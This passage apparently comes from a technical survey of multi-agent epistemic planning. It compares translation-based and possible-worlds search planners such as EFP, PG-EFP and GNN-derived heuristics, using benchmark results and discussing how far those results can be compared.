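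The translated task needs two kinds of atom. One records whether a fact is true now if the plan started in world s, and the other records whether agent i can tell worlds s and s′ apart. Physical actions change the facts, and sensing lets agents tell worlds apart. These atoms determine what each agent knows, by the usual definition of knowledge.

In the post office example, the parcel is at the first office in world s1 and at the second in world s2. Looking for the parcel at the first office lets the parent distinguish s1 from s2. In s2, q is true and the parent can rule out s1, the only other world, so the parent knows q.

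One of their test problems depends entirely on such reasoning. Three agents, a, b and c, each have a number from 1 to 3 on their forehead, and each sees only the other two numbers. One of the numbers is the sum of the other two, so there are nine possible initial worlds. The planner has to find a way for a to learn a's own number, and three steps are enough. Everyone looks at the others, then b says whether b knows that b's number is 1, and then c does the same.

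- If b says yes, a and c have 2 and 3 in some order, and a can see which one c has.
- If b says no and c says yes, a and b have 2 and 1, 2 and 3, or 3 and 2, so b's number tells a the answer.
- If both say no, a has 1.

The size of the translation grows with the square of the number of initial worlds, and n unknown facts can give 2ⁿ worlds. In the muddy children puzzle with seven children, there are 128 worlds and 61,504 atoms. Over 90% of these atoms record which worlds each child can tell apart. The fastest of four planner configurations took 55 seconds, including 9 seconds of search, and one configuration found no plan within 30 minutes. In a version where one child asks the others questions, the fastest configuration took 551 seconds, including 1.5 seconds of search. Preparing the task therefore takes most of the time here too, but because of the number of worlds rather than the depth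 of nesting.

The approach cannot represent false beliefs, because nobody can act unnoticed. In another of Kominis and Geffner's examples, a has to tell c whether q is true without b learning the answer. The planner sends a to the far end of the corridor, where only c can hear. This keeps q secret from b, but b still knows that c now knows whether q is true. The language cannot express a plan that also hides the conversation. Kominis and Geffner's *Multiagent Online Planning with Nested Beliefs and Dialogue* (2017) extends the method to agents with a common goal who choose their actions one at a time during execution.

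### Knowing whether

Muise and colleagues write that "knowing whether" is by far the most common kind of disjunctive knowledge in their applications. *A Lightweight Epistemic Logic and its Application to Planning* (Cooper, Herzig and colleagues, 2021) makes it the basic operator. Let S_a p mean that a knows whether p is true, or "sees" the value of p. These atoms can be nested, so S_b S_a p means that b knows whether a knows whether p. We can then define ordinary knowledge by saying that a knows p if p and S_a p are both true.

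This solves the envelope problem. When Alice looks first, the action adds S_a s and S_b S_a s. Bob now knows that she knows whether s is true, but he doesn't yet know himself. When he looks, the action adds S_b s. He then knows that s is true and that Alice knows whether it is, so he knows that she knows s is true.

The logic still cannot express that the parent knows "p or q" without knowing which is true. Before the errand, it describes the parent as seeing neither p nor q, which is also how it describes a parent who has no idea where the parcel is. Finding the first office empty adds "the parent knows whether p" but nothing about q. The logic also covers only knowledge, so it cannot represent false beliefs.

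In return, deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is only NP-complete, as in ordinary propositional logic. The translation into classical planning takes polynomial time, and planning is PSPACE-complete. The language also has an operator for common knowledge of whether something is true.

The main application is the gossip problem, in which each agent has a secret and two agents share everything they know in each call. Six agents can all learn the six secrets in eight calls, and twelve calls are enough for everyone also to know that everyone knows them. *Simple Epistemic Planning*, by Cooper, Herzig and colleagues, extends the problem to any depth of knowledge and shows that deciding whether a suitable series of calls exists is NP-complete if some agents must not learn certain things. Gossip suits this logic well because nobody can work out one secret from the others, so the logic's missing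 disjunctions don't matter.

### Working out knowledge from what agents see

In *What you get is what you see*, Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2019) use a state that contains only the current values of variables, such as positions and directions, and not what agents know. A perspective function, which the modeller writes as ordinary program code, computes which variables an agent sees in that state. To check a formula about knowledge, the planner calls this function. For "a knows that b knows p", it works out what a sees and then what b sees within that.

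In a simple example with security cameras, everyone knows where the cameras are and how wide their angles of view are, but not which way they are pointing. Camera a knows that camera b sees camera c exactly when b sees c and a sees both. A list of atoms for every position and direction would be infinite, but the function only has to compare a few angles.

Because the planner checks only the formulas that come up during the search, it does not need a translation that grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. Hu and colleagues compared it with Muise and colleagues' 2015 planner on standard benchmarks and reported that it scales significantly better. Neither the depth of nesting nor the number of agents affected its performance.

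| Approach | What the state contains | Can an agent know "p or q" but not which? | Can beliefs be false? | What determines the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muise and colleagues | belief literals | no | yes | depth of nesting |
| Kominis and Geffner | facts for each initial world, and who can tell which worlds apart | yes | no | number of initial worlds |
| Cooper and colleagues | who knows whether what | no | no | same class as classical planning |
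| Hu and colleagues | current values of variables | not with the basic function | no | perspective function |

With the basic perspective function, a parent who sees neither p nor q has the same view whether or not they know that one of the two is true. The modeller could write a function that supplies the missing conclusion, but would have to program that reasoning separately for each domain.

A function that depends only on the current state also gives agents no memory. A 2023 follow-up on "justified perspectives" lets agents keep believing the last value they saw until they see a different one, which is enough to represent Sally's false belief in the Sally-Anne task.

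*Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* (2024) adds false beliefs to the logic of knowing whether. For each fact, an agent can have a true belief, a mistaken belief or no belief either way. Planning still reduces to classical planning and remains PSPACE-complete. However, the actions cover only beliefs about facts and beliefs about other agents' beliefs, with no deeper nesting. The language also can't express that Anne knows Bill isn't observing p but has no idea what he believes about it.

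## Search over possible-worlds states: planners and test results

Translation into classical planning usually limits what agents can know or believe. Planners that keep the possible worlds and links avoid most of these limits, but they have to do the search themselves:

1. Take a state from the queue. If the goal formula is true there, return the actions that led to it.
2. Otherwise, apply every applicable action using the product update.
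3. Contract each resulting state.
4. Discard the states that the search has already reached, and add the rest to the queue.

Breadth-first search explores states in the order it found them, so the first plan it finds is as short as possible. A heuristic search estimates each state's distance to the goal and explores the most promising state first.

### Where time and memory go

In *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025), Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani used a planner called deep to run breadth-first search on standard test problems. In Selective Communication, agents in a corridor pass news to some agents but not to others. In Grapevine, agents move between rooms and share secrets. In Assembly Line, two agents each make part of a product, tell each other whether it came out right, and then assemble the product or start again.

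| Task | States expanded | Total time | Time per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Communication with extra, useless actions, 14-step plan | 47,255 | 239 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
| Grapevine with five agents, 4-step plan | 616 | 62 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Assembly Line with preconditions of depth 9 | 14 | 66 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

The first task is slow because the search visits many states. In Assembly Line, the planner expands only 14 states whatever the depth of the preconditions, but the time rises from 0.04 seconds at depth 4 to 66 seconds at depth 9, and at depth 10 the planner reaches its ten-minute limit. A version whose preconditions use common knowledge takes 0.04 seconds. The planner therefore seems to evaluate nested formulas by following every path of links separately. Evaluating each subformula once per world would avoid this growth.

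The queue and the record of visited states also take up memory, and a single state can be large. Le, Fabiano and colleagues (2018), in *EFP and PG-EFP*, mention a task that starts with two agents and 512 possible worlds. If neither agent can tell any of the worlds apart, there are 2 × 512² = 524,288 links, the number they report. If an action had two events that could both happen in every world, and no agent could tell the events apart, it would double the number of worlds and quadruple the number of links.

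### Recognising repeated states

The usual method for contracting a state is partition refinement. It first groups worlds that have the same facts, then repeatedly splits any group in which only some worlds have a link for a given agent to a given group. When no more splits are possible, each group becomes one world of the contracted state.

In the earlier example of the parent's note, the parcel is there in u1 and u2 but not in u3, so the initial groups are {u1, u2} and {u3}. The husband's relation links u2, but not u1, to u3. This splits {u1, u2}, so all three worlds remain.

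If two branches of the search lead to equivalent states, their contractions have the same structure, but the worlds may have different names. The planner would then need a further bisimulation test to detect the match. According to Bolander and colleagues, the planner for human-robot collaboration by Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann avoids this test with ordered partition refinement, which keeps the groups in an order that depends only on facts and links. For example, groups where p is true might come first, and after a split, the worlds with the link might come before those without it. This gives the order u2, u1, u3, whatever the worlds were called before. If the planner names worlds by their position, equivalent states have identical contractions, and it can look up a new state in a table of visited ones.

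### EFP and Coin in the Box

Le and colleagues' planner EFP (Epistemic Forward Planner) uses breadth-first search and can handle common knowledge and beliefs nested to any depth. Their motivating example is Coin in the Box, the earlier task with three agents and a coin in a locked box. Only A has the key, and A and C are watching the box but B isn't. A wants to find out which side of the coin is up and wants B to know that A has found out, without C noticing.

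The plan is to distract C, signal B to watch, open the box and look inside. If everyone notices the distraction and the signal, the final state needs only four worlds. The box is open in two of them, which A can tell apart but B can't. The box is still closed in the other two, which are the only worlds C considers possible.

### Plan length, agents and depth

Selective Communication shows more clearly what affects search time. An agent can walk along the corridor and shout whether a fact q is true, and everyone in the same room or a neighbouring one hears it. If an agent in room 2 should learn this but an agent in room 4 should not, the speaker has to shout from room 1 or 2, because both agents would hear a shout from room 3.

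Le and colleagues compared EFP with RP-MEP, the planner by Muise and colleagues that translates nested beliefs into atoms. The table gives times in seconds.

| Agents | Plan length | EFP, depth 1 | EFP, depth 3 | RP-MEP, depth 1 | RP-MEP, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 10.7 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.36 | 10.8 |
| 7 | 9 | 23.7 | 24 | 0.32 | 12.7 |

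With seven agents, each additional plan step makes EFP take about three times as long, while depth has almost no effect. RP-MEP's running time hardly changes with plan length but rises with depth, reaching about five minutes at depth 4. On five-step plans, EFP takes less than three times as long with seven agents as with three, even though the corridor also grows from four rooms to eight.

### Storing states as possibilities

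*EFP 2.0* (Fabiano, Burigana and colleagues, 2020) checks for repeated states, which the first EFP did not do, and stores states in a new way, as possibilities. A possibility gives each atom a truth value and each agent the set of possibilities that the agent considers possible. These sets may be circular. For example, if Anne knows that she is in possibility w, her set in w contains only w itself.

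This representation makes it easy to reuse old states. When Anne looks at the coin without Bill noticing, the product update creates copies of the worlds Bill considers possible. With possibilities, his part of the new state can point to the old possibilities instead. Bisimilar worlds also count as the same possibility, so in principle no separate contraction is needed. The program still has to detect when two descriptions define the same possibility, and Fabiano and colleagues left a check based on bisimulation to future work.

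They tested the different versions on Grapevine with four agents and a limit of 25 minutes. Times are again in seconds.

| Plan length | Worlds and links, no contraction | Worlds and links, contraction | Possibilities | Possibilities, no repeat check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 275 | 111 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | timeout | 776 | 37 | 124 |
| 6 | timeout | timeout | 109 | 428 |

The repeat check makes the six-step search about four times faster. The version with possibilities and the repeat check takes 109 seconds for six steps with four agents and 20 seconds with three.

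Contraction does not always save time. On a seven-step Coin in the Box task, it reduces the time from 317 to 38 seconds. In Collaboration and Communication, agents look for boxes in a corridor and tell each other where the boxes are. On a seven-step task of this kind with three agents, contraction increases the time from 92 to 142 seconds, presumably because there is too little to merge. Possibilities are fastest on both tasks, at 7 and 12 seconds.

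### Heuristics from simplified plans

Le and colleagues also built PG-EFP, which estimates distances with a planning graph. In classical planning, the first layer of such a graph contains the current facts. Each later layer adds everything the available actions could achieve, without removing anything. The number of the first layer containing a subgoal is a rough estimate of how many steps that subgoal needs. Instead of facts, PG-EFP's layers contain small epistemic states, each describing what an action would change and who would notice. It adds up the estimates for all subgoals.

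On a Collaboration and Communication task with a six-step plan, PG-EFP took 4 seconds and EFP took 279. On a logistics problem with 66 facts and 84 actions, PG-EFP found a 31-step plan in 23 minutes, while EFP reached the 25-minute limit. On very short plans, PG-EFP can be slower because it first has to build the graphs.

PG-EFP also timed out on some Selective Communication tasks that EFP solved in under two seconds. Le and colleagues attribute this to goals about what an agent does not know. Their definition of the planning graph does mishandle negation. Suppose Anne knows that a coin shows heads, and the goal is for her not to know this. Turning the coin over in front of her would achieve it. But the graph never discards the initial state, so "Anne knows that the coin shows heads" counts as achievable in every layer. A negated knowledge formula counts as achievable only if the formula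 it negates does not, so the goal never appears in the graph.

Fabiano, Platt and colleagues' later version of the planner, *H-EFP*, combines several heuristics in a portfolio. One counts satisfied subgoals, and three others use planning graphs.

### Learning to estimate the distance

Briglia and colleagues instead train graph neural networks, which learn from examples to predict a number from a graph. An epistemic state is already a graph, with worlds as nodes and agents' links as labelled edges. The researchers add nodes for the goal formula, since the same state can be close to one goal and far from another. The network updates each node's values twice using its neighbours' values, averages the values over all nodes, and converts the result into an estimated distance to the goal.

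The planner generates the training data by exploring sample tasks depth-first up to a limit, randomly skipping some branches. It labels each state with the distance to the nearest goal state it found, and leaves out states from which it found no goal. A single run can yield tens of thousands of examples.

The search adds the estimate to the number of steps taken so far. It solved 75 of 79 tasks this way, but only 49 when it used the estimate alone. In one test with a different encoding of the worlds, the search without the step count returned a plan with 1,951 actions for a task that needs six.

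For the main comparison, Briglia and colleagues trained one network per problem and tested it on new tasks of the same kind. The expanded-state counts are averages over the middle half of the tasks that both methods solved.

| Problem | Solved with network | Solved breadth-first | States expanded with network | States expanded breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration and Communication | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 65 | 610 |
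| Selective Communication | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 49 | 114 |
| Selective Communication with useless actions | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6,188 | 7,918 |
| Coin in the Box | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 75 | 102 |
| Assembly Line | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 10 | 14 |
| Grapevine | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 157 | 448 |
| All | 59 of 66 | 61 of 66 | 64 | 242 |

The networks reduced the number of expanded states to about a quarter, but the typical time was about the same, 1.0 seconds compared with 0.9. Briglia and colleagues expect that evaluating many states at once would make the networks faster. The networks did worst on Grapevine, where they failed on two tasks that breadth-first search solved in 2 and 4 seconds. Briglia and colleagues attribute this to solutions being rare there and to similar-looking states sometimes needing very different plans.

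### Does the learning transfer?

Briglia and colleagues also trained a network only on problems from Grapevine and from Collaboration and Communication, then tested it on those domains as well as others. Search guided by the network expanded 288 states on average, compared with 389 for breadth-first search, and both solved 55 of 59 tasks. They conclude that the method generalises well to unseen problems.

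Their detailed results don't support this. On the problems missing from its training, the network expanded more states than breadth-first search in 16 of the 27 solved tasks, fewer in 8, and the same number in 3. It also expanded exactly the same number of states as a network from another of their experiments on all 44 test tasks that both solved, even though that network had different training tasks and a different encoding of the worlds. The most likely explanation is that each network gave nearly the same estimate to every state, so the step count and the order of ties determined the search. This would also explain why the transferred network's plans were always the same length as those from breadth-first search.

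The comparison with H-EFP's heuristics supports the same conclusion. Of 75 tasks, the transferred network and plain breadth-first search each solved 64, while the best single heuristic solved 62. The weakest heuristic solved 37, but these included seven gossip tasks that neither the network nor breadth-first search could solve. This supports using several heuristics together.

Briglia and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Engesser and colleagues that simplifies epistemic states into feature vectors of limited size for reinforcement learning. They also note that language models can help design heuristics or formalise planning problems, but leave combining these models with epistemic planning to future work.

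### How far the results are comparable

Two papers can use the same name for different tasks. Coin in the Box with three agents has 31 actions in Le and colleagues' tests and 21 in the EFP 2.0 tests. For Assembly Line, both papers list two agents, four facts and six actions. EFP took 1.9 seconds at every depth up to 20 in the 2018 tests, but in the 2020 tests it took 26 seconds at depth 6 and timed out at depth 8, so either the tasks or the program must have changed.

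Some of the older run times may also be for incorrect plans. When Fabiano and colleagues reran the first EFP, it returned wrong plans on every Grapevine task and on the longer Coin in the Box tasks. They traced the errors to bugs in how it built and updated initial states. The 2018 Grapevine result, in which EFP seemed far less sensitive to depth than RP-MEP, is therefore doubtful. The same contrast in Selective Communication is more reliable, because Fabiano and colleagues report no wrong plans there.

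Comparing different kinds of planner raises further problems. RP-MEP's own input language requires modellers to write an action's effects on beliefs by hand. Fabiano and colleagues, who designed E-PDDL, warn that modellers who do this can easily omit or misstate some effects. Le and colleagues could not test RP-MEP on Assembly Line because the input became too large to write by hand.

Planners can also differ in how they compute an action's effects. The first version of EFP corrects an agent's false beliefs before applying the product update, so a plan that relies on this correction may fail in a planner that uses the standard update. A common language such as EPDDL can ensure that planners are given the same task, but a fair comparison also requires them to use the same update.

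The most informative comparisons therefore change one part of a single planner, as in the tests of possibilities and of the networks trained for each problem. Even then, the result can depend on the measure, since these networks clearly improve on breadth-first search in states expanded but not in running time or tasks solved.
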